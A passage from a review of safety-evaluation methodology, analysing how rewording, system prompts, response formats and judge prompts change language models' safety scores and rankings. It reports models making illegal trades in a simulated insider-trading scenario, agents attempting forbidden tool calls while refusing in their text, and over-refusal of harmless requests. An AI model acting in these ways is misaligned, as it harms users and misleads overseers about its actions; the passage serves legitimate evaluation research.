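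The same request can get different labels on repeated runs even at temperature zero, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure this variation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the most new failures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests got more than one label across the five runs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports some variation between runs, which moved the difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests by 1 to 6 points.

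Larsen's results differ from a floor of zero partly because of the choice of labels. The judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and many responses near a boundary moved between neighbouring labels. Across 20 combinations of seed and temperature, 24.9% of requests changed label on average. With only two labels, this fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

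The judge was also inconsistent because it ran at a non-zero temperature. With Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature zero, 81 requests had labels that changed between runs. For at least 9 of them, all five responses were identical, so the judge must have caused the change. To estimate the noise floor of a safety score, an evaluator needs to rerun both the model and the judge.

At temperature 1, the share of requests with changing labels rose to between 13% and 24%. At temperature zero, the refusal label changed across Zhou and colleagues' five forms for 15% to 18% of requests with the GPT models, 24% with DeepSeek-V3, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and labels differ, so the comparison shows only that rewording can change labels at least as often as sampling noise does.

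Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1. More runs would make the model's score more precise, but only for the wording tested.

Counting a request as unsafe if any of its repeated samples is harmful can also reorder models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models 10,000 times each at temperature 1. With one response per request at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful content for 1.6% of the requests. The share with at least one harmful response in 10,000 was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. Llama appeared safer than Qwen until about 1,000 responses per request. "Unsafe at least once" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states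 how many prompt forms and runs it covers.

Angell and colleagues then had a language model write 25 neutral rewordings of almost every request and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each one. Rewording often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5 7B's probability rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst rewording. When both probabilities are tiny, a change that large has little effect on a single response, but it matters when millions of people use the model.

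*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) offers the clearest side-by-side comparison of rewording and repetition, though it uses only one scenario. In the simulation, an AI trading agent at a company in financial trouble receives an inside tip, and evaluators count how often it makes the illegal trade. Henselmans and Prinzhorn tested seven models on 36 variants with the same dilemma, running each variant 300 times at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B never made the trade. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trades differed by 88.7 percentage points between the highest and lowest variants.

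Llama's rate ranged from 43% to 88% when only the name of the fictional company changed. With 300 runs, a rate in this range has a standard error of less than 3 points, and when Henselmans and Prinzhorn ran the original wording in six batches of 300, the rates varied far less between batches than between variants. This is strong evidence that the wording mattered. The wording changed how far Llama trailed GPT-5 but could not put Llama ahead, because GPT-5's rate was always zero. An experiment with one scenario also can't separate the model-by-prompt interaction from the three-way interaction of model, prompt and scenario.

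### Models that do worse on a published test prompt

Scheurer and colleagues had already released the trading scenario in November 2023. All four models that made the illegal trade did so more often with the published wording than on average across the variants. This is the opposite of benchmark developers' usual worry, that models will do too well on public tests after seeing them in training.

Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, followed this up with 200 new rewordings. A quarter were much shorter than the original, a quarter slightly shorter, a quarter slightly longer and a quarter much longer. Each ran 100 times on each model. They describe four patterns:

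- Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade in any wording.
- Llama 2 made it more often as the text got longer, and the published wording did not stand out from others of similar length.
- Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 and two Mistral models did worst on the published wording and others of about the same length.
- Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 reacted most sharply. Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs with the published wording and almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published wording and almost never with much shorter ones.

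An evaluator who used only the published wording would conclude that Llama 3.3 is far less safe than Qwen 3, but one who used a much shorter version would find almost no difference.

The cause is uncertain. The Aithos Foundation, the research group behind both studies, argues in a fuller account, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 may have seen the scenario in training and become more sensitive to it. Both models' training data extend past the scenario's publication. But some of the older models, whose training data end before then, also did worst near the published wording, so their results need another explanation. The foundation suggests that the length and structure of the published text may draw out the behaviour.

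That explanation could cover the newer models too. For Qwen 3, new rewordings of similar length produced rates close to that of the published text, which is hard to explain if the model is reacting to memorised text. Researchers who design a scenario to study misbehaviour also tend to keep a version that produces it, so most rewordings would look safer. Testing the same models before and after training on the published text would distinguish these explanations, but neither study did this.

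### Fixed prompts compared with newly generated ones

Some developers avoid the problem of public prompts by generating new ones for each test. This can change the rankings a great deal, but the new prompts usually differ from the old ones in more than wording.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared the rankings of 24 models on a fixed leaderboard and on newly generated prompts. The two safety rankings were essentially unrelated (Kendall's tau = −0.016). GPT-4o fell from 7th place to 22nd, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from 21st to 3rd.

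Most of this disagreement comes from which tests the leaderboard combines, not from wording. Its safety score averages nine tests, of which seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and two measure whether its output contains harmful language. Models that refused most readily tended to do well on the refusal tests but poorly on the other two, so the average hid the differences between models. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670.

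A tau of 0.67 means that about one pair of models in six still changed order. Three independently generated sets of new prompts ranked the models in nearly the same way (an average tau of 0.93), so the particular sample of prompts is not the main reason. But the new prompts contain different requests from the old ones, and the selection procedure favoured requests on which models differed. The remaining disagreement between the old and new rankings therefore combines the effects of wording, content and difficulty.

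The ranks of individual models may also be unreliable, because *SSP-Bench* reports two conflicting sets of scores for the generated safety prompts. Google's Gemma-3-27B has a safety rate of 85.5% in the main ranking but 13.5% in a comparison of two judges, even though *SSP-Bench* names the same judge for both figures.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) made a similar comparison with 14 models, replacing 2024 prompts with newly generated ones and keeping the same judge. Scores ran from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. On English prompts, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while xAI's Grok 4.3 fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. Kimi K2 went from 0.07 ahead of Grok 4.3 to 0.10 behind, and the second gap is more than three standard errors. Here too, the new prompts differ from the old in content as well as wording, and they cover 21 additional kinds of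 risk.

The translations in *AIR-BENCH Live* are a better controlled test, because every new English prompt also appears in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and about 0.53 in the others. Gemini therefore led by 0.16 in English but trailed by about 0.04 in the other languages, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that translation affects models differently.

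The evidence is weakest for the newest models. All five models in Zhou and colleagues' study date from 2024 or 2025. *AIR-BENCH Live* includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both had perfect scores on the old and new prompts. However, a filter on the companies' servers blocked every new prompt before it reached the model, so the scores on those prompts measure the filter, and how the two models themselves react to rewording remains unknown.

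## Experiments that change the system prompt or the response interface

Most of the rewording experiments kept the model's task the same, but evaluators can also change the task by asking a model to judge an action instead of taking it, or by adding a safety instruction to the system prompt. These changes widen the gaps between models' scores much more than paraphrases do. The wider gaps are not necessarily measurement error, because a model that gets different instructions may have a good reason to respond differently.

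### Asking for a verdict or for an action

The *response interface* is the form in which a test has the model respond. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, compared three interfaces on the same situations. They wrote 300 pairs of scenarios in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as delivering a dataset to a recipient. Both versions in a pair have the same task, history and proposed tool call. They differ in one fact, which makes the action safe in one version and unsafe in the other. There are four types of fact, with 75 pairs each:

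- *Authorization*: whether a record authorises the action.
- *Constraint*: whether an explicit rule permits it.
- *Effect*: what the action would do, such as release individual medical details or only regional totals.
- *Scope or consent*: whether the agreed purpose and audience cover it.

Under the first interface, the model acts as a reviewer without tools and gives a *verdict*, ALLOW or BLOCK. Under the second, *approve-or-stop*, it acts as the agent and must either issue the proposed tool call or stop. Under the third, *free action*, it continues the work and may issue the call, do something else or stop. The software records only the model's first response and doesn't run any tools.

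Chen and colleagues measure how much the safety fact changes the response:

sensitivity of verdicts = P(BLOCK | unsafe) − P(BLOCK | safe)

sensitivity of actions = P(takes the action | safe) − P(takes the action | unsafe)

A model that always or never blocks scores 0 points, and one that gets every case right scores 100. The table gives the results over all 300 pairs.

| Model | Verdict | Approve-or-stop | Free action |
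|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

Every model is less sensitive when it acts than when it judges, which is a main effect of the interface. But the drop ranges from 16 points for Mistral to 57 for GLM. GLM falls from third place to last, and from 5 points ahead of Mistral to 36 points behind. When free to act, GLM made the proposed call in 100% of the safe cases and 98.3% of the unsafe ones.

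The model-by-prompt interaction has a standard deviation of 9.6 points between verdicts and free actions. It was 3.2 points across the five surface forms in the previous section, but the 3.2 is for a single rate and the 9.6 is for a difference between two rates.

The effect of the interface also depended on the combination of model and type of fact. DeepSeek's sensitivity to explicit rules fell from 88.3 points for verdicts to 5.8 for free actions, while its sensitivity to scope and consent fell only from 32.0 to 22.7. Qwen's sensitivity to explicit rules stayed high for free actions, at 79.6.

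To summarise such changes, Chen and colleagues ranked all 24 combinations of model and fact type under each interface. Spearman's rho was 0.817 between verdicts and approve-or-stop, but 0.470 between verdicts and free actions. Both figures compare rankings of the combinations, not rankings of the six models. For the models' overall scores in the table, rho is 0.54 between verdicts and approve-or-stop and 0.60 between verdicts and free actions. Six models are too few to show which interface agrees better with the verdicts.

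Two annotators checked 120 of the pairs, and both passed 105 of them on every criterion. Most of their doubts were about whether the unsafe fact made the action a violation. Unclear pairs would probably lower sensitivity under all three interfaces, so they are a poor explanation for GLM's fall.

### Separating the framing from the choices

Approve-or-stop differs from free action in both framing and choice. Its prompt presents the response as a checkpoint, where the model only makes a decision, no tool runs and no further turn follows. The model also has only two options. Chen and colleagues therefore ran all four combinations of framing and choice on the same pairs.

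| Model | Checkpoint, two options | Checkpoint, free choice | Natural, two options | Natural, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 |

The first and last columns essentially repeat the approve-or-stop and free-action tests. No score changed by more than 2.6 points between the two experiments, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. The larger differences between columns far exceed this.

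Averaged over the two kinds of choice, the checkpoint framing raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8 points for MiniMax and 29 for GLM. But when the choice was free, it lowered Mistral's sensitivity by 3 points and left MiniMax's unchanged.

Averaged over the two framings, limiting the models to two options raised sensitivity by 20 points for DeepSeek and 13 for Qwen, but lowered it by 6 for Gemma and 4 for Mistral. Under the natural framing, DeepSeek scored 22 points higher than Mistral with two options but 28 points lower with a free choice.

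Chen and colleagues used Wald tests to check whether the six models' effects differed by more than chance would produce. If the effects were all equal, the test statistic would exceed 11 only about 5% of the time. It was 107 for the framing, 381 for the choices and 349 for their interaction.

The models chose one of the extra options in only 111 of 43,200 responses, and DeepSeek never did. DeepSeek's 32-point drop under the natural framing must therefore come from how it reacted to the instructions. The two-option prompt explicitly instructs the model to stop if it would not take the proposed action, and this reminder may have affected DeepSeek more than Mistral.

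### Three system prompts for the same agents

A system prompt can have effects of similar size. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models as agents in fields such as medicine, finance and law. The requests asked for restricted data, such as patient records, and most tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. Each model ran with a neutral system prompt and two extended versions of it. The safety version added an instruction to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and the encouraging version added an instruction to call tools proactively. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

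| Model | Neutral | Safety | Encouraging | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Claude ranks first under all three prompts, but the order of the other models changes. GPT-5.2 is 35 points ahead of DeepSeek with the safety prompt and 34 points behind it with the encouraging one. Spearman's rho between the rankings under these two prompts is 0.14. The model-by-prompt interaction has a standard deviation of 12.6 points, or 7.2 without DeepSeek, the only model that made fewer forbidden calls when encouraged to use tools.

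Each percentage comes from about 750 runs but only 42 scenarios, so the published margins of error of about 3 points are too narrow. This makes the order of Grok, GPT-5.2 and Kimi under the neutral prompt uncertain, because their scores are within 3 points of each other, but it can't explain the reversal between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. The tests ran in February 2026, and the developers of Claude and GPT have since released several newer models, so the table is better evidence of how much prompts can change scores than of today's ranking.

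*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar difference between two Llama models. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt raised the safety rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.7% to 14.8%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 23.6% to 60.6%. Part of the contrast comes from using percentage points, but the odds also rose more for the 70B model, by a factor of about 5 compared with about 3 for the 8B model.

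In many of the safe runs in *Mind the GAP*, the model called no tools. The safety prompt raised the share of runs without tool calls from 22% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The encouraging prompt raised DeepSeek's share from 7% to 35%, which explains its odd result. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time under the neutral prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead mostly reflects avoiding tools rather than better judgement.

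That conclusion is too strong. Calling no tools is a correct response to a request for forbidden data, so excluding those runs removes many of a careful model's successes. To settle the matter, we would need to know how often each model also fails to use tools for legitimate requests. The study included such requests, but it reports how often they led to forbidden calls, not how often the model left the permitted work undone.

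The study also compared the models' final text with their tool calls. With the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. Claude had done so in 7% of its text refusals. In some of these runs the model may have fetched the data and then declined to reveal it. Still, grading only the text will give a different comparison of the two models than grading the tool calls.

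### A change of threshold or a change of ability

A safety prompt could make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply more inclined to refuse everything. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. In this theory, each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests it refuses. Then

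*d′* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Discriminability*, *d′*, measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily.

In this invented example, every response is either a refusal or full compliance. Model A has a *d′* of 2.4 and model B a *d′* of 2.0 under both prompts. Prompt 2 lowers A's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 and B's from 0.5 to −0.4.

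| | Unsafe compliance, prompt 1 | Unsafe compliance, prompt 2 | Over-refusal, prompt 1 | Over-refusal, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Model B | 31% | 8% | 7% | 27% |

On unsafe compliance alone, B goes from much less safe than A to safer than A under prompt 2. B does give less harmful help under this prompt, but it is no better at recognising harm and now refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests. The change in ranking is therefore not evidence that prompt 2 improved B's judgement.

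A reversal like this can happen only if prompt 2 shifts the two thresholds by different amounts. If it lowered both by the same amount, both rates of unsafe compliance would fall and A would stay ahead.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured response bias and discriminability for 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. Each family had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Within each family, the prompts had three levels of detail, from vague advice to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, and three wordings at each level. Ten open-weight models responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under each prompt.

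The prompts mainly changed the threshold for refusing. The average threshold (criterion) was 0.55 with the prompts that favour answering and 0.30 with those that favour refusing, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. For a model with a discriminability (*d′*) of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Average discriminability differed much less between families, ranging from 2.25 to 2.46 in the comparisons the study reports. More detailed prompts also lowered the threshold without reliably changing discriminability.

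These results show a main effect of the prompt on the threshold, but they do not give the size of the model-by-prompt interaction. The statistical model has terms for the AI model, the prompt family and the level of detail, but not for their combinations. Any interaction is therefore included in the unexplained variation in the criterion, which was 2.5 times as large as the variation due to prompt family. Some of that unexplained variation is noise, so a large interaction is possible but not established.

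The evidence for the newest models is weak because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, and only eight of the 28 requests that all models shared were harmful. The labels are also rough. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did most of the judging, and the final labels matched a human rater's on 69% of 105 responses. Clarifying questions and offers of a safe alternative counted as failures to refuse, even when the model gave no harmful help.

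*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a more general limit of the formulas, which assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of request. If it varies more for harmful requests, changing the threshold alone can change the calculated *d′*.

*SameFact* measures sensitivity as H − F, with blocking or stopping in place of refusal. According to the theory, a shift in threshold can lower this difference even if *d′* stays the same. GLM's verdicts blocked 59.4% of unsafe actions and 0.6% of safe ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.7. When free to act, GLM held back in 1.7% of the unsafe cases and none of the safe ones. A much higher threshold for stopping could explain this without any loss of discriminability, but GLM stopped so rarely that a loss is also possible. Gemma's *d′*, by contrast, falls from about 2.4 for verdicts to 0.9 for free actions, because it held back in only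 25% of the unsafe cases and in 5.6% of the safe ones.

Even then, the model's internal activity may still encode the safety fact. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B. It trained a simple classifier to detect unsafe actions from a model's internal activity while the model gave verdicts, then applied the classifier while the model chose actions. The classifier's best scores were between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a change to the internal activity that strongly pushed verdicts towards BLOCK had at most 4% of the effect on actions that a change designed for actions had. The gap between verdicts and actions therefore seems to be a stable property of these models rather than noise.

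### Equivalent wordings and different test conditions

These results are a reason not to treat such differences as measurement error. A prompt that tells an agent to call tools proactively sets a different task from one that tells it to check authorisation first. If the models rank differently under the two prompts, the evaluator has learned something true about their behaviour. Gupta and Tanwisuth make the same point about their own study, which compares prompts that set different tasks, not equivalent prompts.

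The objection holds for these studies, but not for every change of prompt. Some wordings should give the same result, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) compares them to the parallel forms of a psychological test, which are supposed to be interchangeable. If changing only the surface of the prompt changes the result, the test is unreliable.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models as judges, draws a useful distinction between edits to a text that change the correct verdict and edits that don't. The distinction depends on the judging criterion rather than the size of the edit, since changing two words can change the correct verdict and rewriting a paragraph can leave it the same. For example, making a text more formal changes the correct verdict if the judge is rating tone, but not if it is rating whether a claim is overstated.

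The same test works for prompts once the evaluator has decided what the score should measure. Two prompts are *equivalent wordings* if they give the model the same role, information, options and priorities, so that their differences give it no reason to respond differently. They are *different test conditions* if any of those four things differs. A new scaffold or a switch from open questions to multiple choice can also create a different condition.

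In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, and also asked reversed questions, such as whether it would be a mistake. The situation and the correct decision were the same, but answering "no" to a reversed question meant that the model should act. For 4 of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no". Anyone who ranked the models using only the first kind of question would mistake that preference for caution.

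Other cases are harder to classify, such as the two-option instruction in *SameFact*. It formally changes what the model may do, so it creates a new condition. But DeepSeek never used the additional options, and it could stop in both versions. An evaluator testing whether DeepSeek obeys a rule could reasonably have written either prompt, and would have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

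In the statistics section's terms, equivalent wordings are random and test conditions are fixed. Evaluators should therefore report results for each condition separately, because averaging them requires deciding how common each condition is. Based on the results in *Mind the GAP*, a company that always uses the safety prompt would get a safe rate of 73% from GPT-5.2 and 38% from DeepSeek. A company that uses the neutral and encouraging prompts equally often would get about 24% from GPT-5.2 and 36% from DeepSeek.

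A difference between conditions still causes error when someone uses a score from one to predict behaviour in another. GLM's verdicts validly measure how it judges proposed actions, but anyone who used them to predict its own actions would expect it to avoid about 59% of the unsafe ones, and it avoided fewer than 2%.

An evaluator needs several equivalent wordings of each condition to separate the effect of the condition from the effect of its wording. *SameFact* averages its verdicts over four wordings but uses only one for each action interface, and *Mind the GAP* uses one version of each system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three wordings for every condition but pooled them before the analysis. Particular wordings could therefore have caused some of the reordering in these studies, but probably only a small part, since the interaction for ordinary paraphrases of safety requests was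 about 2 points, compared with 10 to 13 here.

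## Experiments that reword the judge's instructions

The wording of the judge prompt can also interact with the tested model. This interaction is easier to isolate than the earlier ones because the evaluator can collect the models' responses once and grade the same text with several judge prompts. Any change in the scores must then come from the grading.

### How a judge prompt can favour one model

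A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for scores of correct answers that works equally well for harmful ones:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

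Suppose 5% of model A's responses and 20% of model B's are harmful. Under judge prompt 1, the judge flags half of the harmful responses and none of the harmless ones, so the measured rates are 2.5% for A and 10% for B. Under judge prompt 2, it flags 90% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones, so the rates are 9.25% and 22%. The change of prompt is an interaction because it widens the gap between the models from 7.5 points to 12.75, although A still looks safer under both prompts.

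If the judge has the same error rates for every model and does better than guessing, a new judge prompt can widen or narrow the gaps between models but can't reorder them. The order can change only if the error rates differ between models. For example, model A might refuse at length and describe the danger it won't help with, which could lead the judge to flag 20% of A's harmless responses under judge prompt 2 instead of 5%. A's measured rate of harmful responses would then be 23.5%, and model B would look safer.

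*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) works through an example in which two equally safe systems get average scores of 46% and 60% for this reason. It adds that studies of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) rarely report the judge's error rates for each tested model.

Style is one likely source of such differences. *Style Over Substance* (2026) added text that made harmful replies sound safe, or refusals sound dangerous, without changing their content. Two people checked 100 cases in which the added text flipped a judge's verdict and found the judge wrong in 90. The judge prompt already contained a warning about refusals followed by dangerous detail, but it wasn't enough. A shorter judge prompt that covered only content closed the gap.

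### Twelve judge prompts for the same responses

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how rewording the judge's instructions affects a ranking of six models. Each model gave one response to each of 400 requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the responses under 12 judge prompts.

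Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts. Each asked for either a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment, and each either gave the judge the persona of a safety expert or was neutral. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. All 12 prompts defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. The table gives the unsafe compliance rates in percent, with averages added.

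| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | GPT-4.1 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, persona, 1 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Claims, persona, 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claims, persona, 3 | 33.3 | 21.1 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 4.2 | 18.7 | 15.8 |
| Claims, neutral, 1 | 21.1 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
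| Claims, neutral, 2 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Claims, neutral, 3 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 14.6 | 2.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 |
| Overall, persona, 1 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 16.8 | 12.9 |
| Overall, persona, 2 | 23.0 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| Overall, persona, 3 | 37.4 | 22.1 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 0.5 | 21.9 | 17.5 |
| Overall, neutral, 1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 18.1 | 14.5 |
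| Overall, neutral, 2 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Overall, neutral, 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 5.2 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 21.8 | 17.6 |
| Average | 26.2 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 12.2 |

DeepSeek V3's rate runs from 13.3% to 37.5% on identical responses, while GPT-4.1's stays between 3.2% and 5.2%.

Wording mattered more than whether the judge assessed responses claim by claim or overall. The third wording gave the highest average in all four combinations, and averaged 17.0% across them, compared with 11.0% for the first wording and 8.4% for the second. The same jump appears with the neutral prompts, which have no expert, although Zhang suggests that different descriptions of the expert made the judge more or less strict. DeepSeek V3 scored 21.1% when the neutral system prompt read "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% when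 it read "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". The paper prints the system prompts but only outlines the user messages that went with them, so differences in those messages may be the cause.

Zhang ran each judge prompt once, at temperature zero, so the experiment doesn't show how much scores vary between identical runs. But a 24-point swing amounts to almost 100 responses, and judges don't usually vary that much when the same prompt is repeated. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reran identical prompts on 25 judges, and their Claude Sonnet judge gave the same verdict 99% of the time when it checked facts or rated summaries.

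### Dividing the variance in the table

Zhang did not split the variance by source. The figures below come from applying the formulas in the statistics section to the 72 published rates.

For DeepSeek V3 under the last judge prompt, the model and judge-prompt averages predict 26.2 + 17.6 − 12.2 = 31.7% before rounding. The actual rate is 37.5%, so the residual is +5.8 points. GPT-4.1's residual under the same prompt is −4.7. Squaring the model effects, judge-prompt effects and residuals and adding up each kind over all 72 cells gives:

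| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4,694 | 71% | 5 | 939 |
| Judge prompt | 1,216 | 18% | 11 | 111 |
| Interaction and noise | 729 | 11% | 55 | 13.3 |

The interaction variance of 13.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6 points. With one judge prompt, the interaction gives the difference between two models a standard error of √(2 × 13.3), or about 5.1 points. The usual error bar leaves this out. For two models near 15% on 400 requests, it would be about 2.5 points without pairing, which is half the error from the interaction.

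The variance of the models' true averages is (939 − 13.3)/12 = 77. The generalizability coefficient *G* is therefore 77/(77 + 13.3) = 0.85 for one judge prompt and 77/(77 + 4.4) = 0.95 for three. These values treat the 400 requests and the models' responses as fixed. They are high because the six models' averages range widely, from 1.6% to 26.2%.

The 5.1-point standard error doesn't fit every pair of models. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 has a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the judge prompts, but it ranges from 10 to 32 points, so the same model scores higher under every prompt. The gap between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet has a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, but which of the two scores higher depends on the judge prompt.

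### Stretched gaps and real crossings

Most of the interaction follows the pattern that equal error rates would produce, in which models with higher rates have larger swings. When a judge prompt raises the six-model average by 1 point, DeepSeek V3's rate typically rises by 2.0 points, GLM-5's and Claude Sonnet's by 1.4, Kimi K2.5's by 1.1 and GPT-4.1's by 0.1, while MiniMax M2's hardly changes. John Tukey's standard test for this pattern attributes 82% of the interaction (599 of the 729) to it. The remainder, which includes noise, has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

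Switching to odds removes only some of the stretching. From the lowest rate to the highest, the odds rise by a factor of 3.9 for DeepSeek V3, 4.2 for GLM-5, 5.3 for Kimi K2.5 and 5.6 for Claude Sonnet. GPT-4.1 now stands out instead of DeepSeek V3, with a factor of 1.7, perhaps because the few harmful responses it gives are clear cases under any wording. MiniMax M2 moves in the opposite direction from the other five models. It averages 2.8% under the claim-by-claim prompts and 0.4% under the overall ones, while the others all average higher under the overall ones.

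Only two of the 15 pairs of models change order across the 12 judge prompts. GLM-5 looks worse than Claude Sonnet under the first judge prompt in the table (7.9% against 5.8%) and better under the seventh (15.0% against 16.8%). GLM-5 has the higher rate under nine of the prompts, Claude Sonnet under two, and they tie under one. Kimi K2.5 has a higher rate than Claude Sonnet under one judge prompt, by 0.6 points, or about two responses. Zhang reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89 between rankings, so two judge prompts disagree on average about fewer than one of the 15 pairs.

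Zhang also gives a much more alarming figure for reversals between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet. When the 400 requests were repeatedly resampled, at least two of the 12 judge prompts disagreed about the order of the pair in 83.6% of the samples. With 12 prompts, at least two will usually disagree when the models' scores are close. The figure is 55.8% even for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, which tie once in the full data and never reverse order. The chance that one new judge prompt would reverse a pair is far lower.

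The difference between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet seems to depend on the type of assessment. GLM-5's rate averages 3.8 points higher than Claude Sonnet's under the claim-by-claim prompts, and the two are practically equal under the overall ones. But Claude Sonnet was also the judge, so it graded its own responses. If it favours its own writing more under one type of prompt than the other, that would produce the same pattern, and only a test with a different judge could rule this out.

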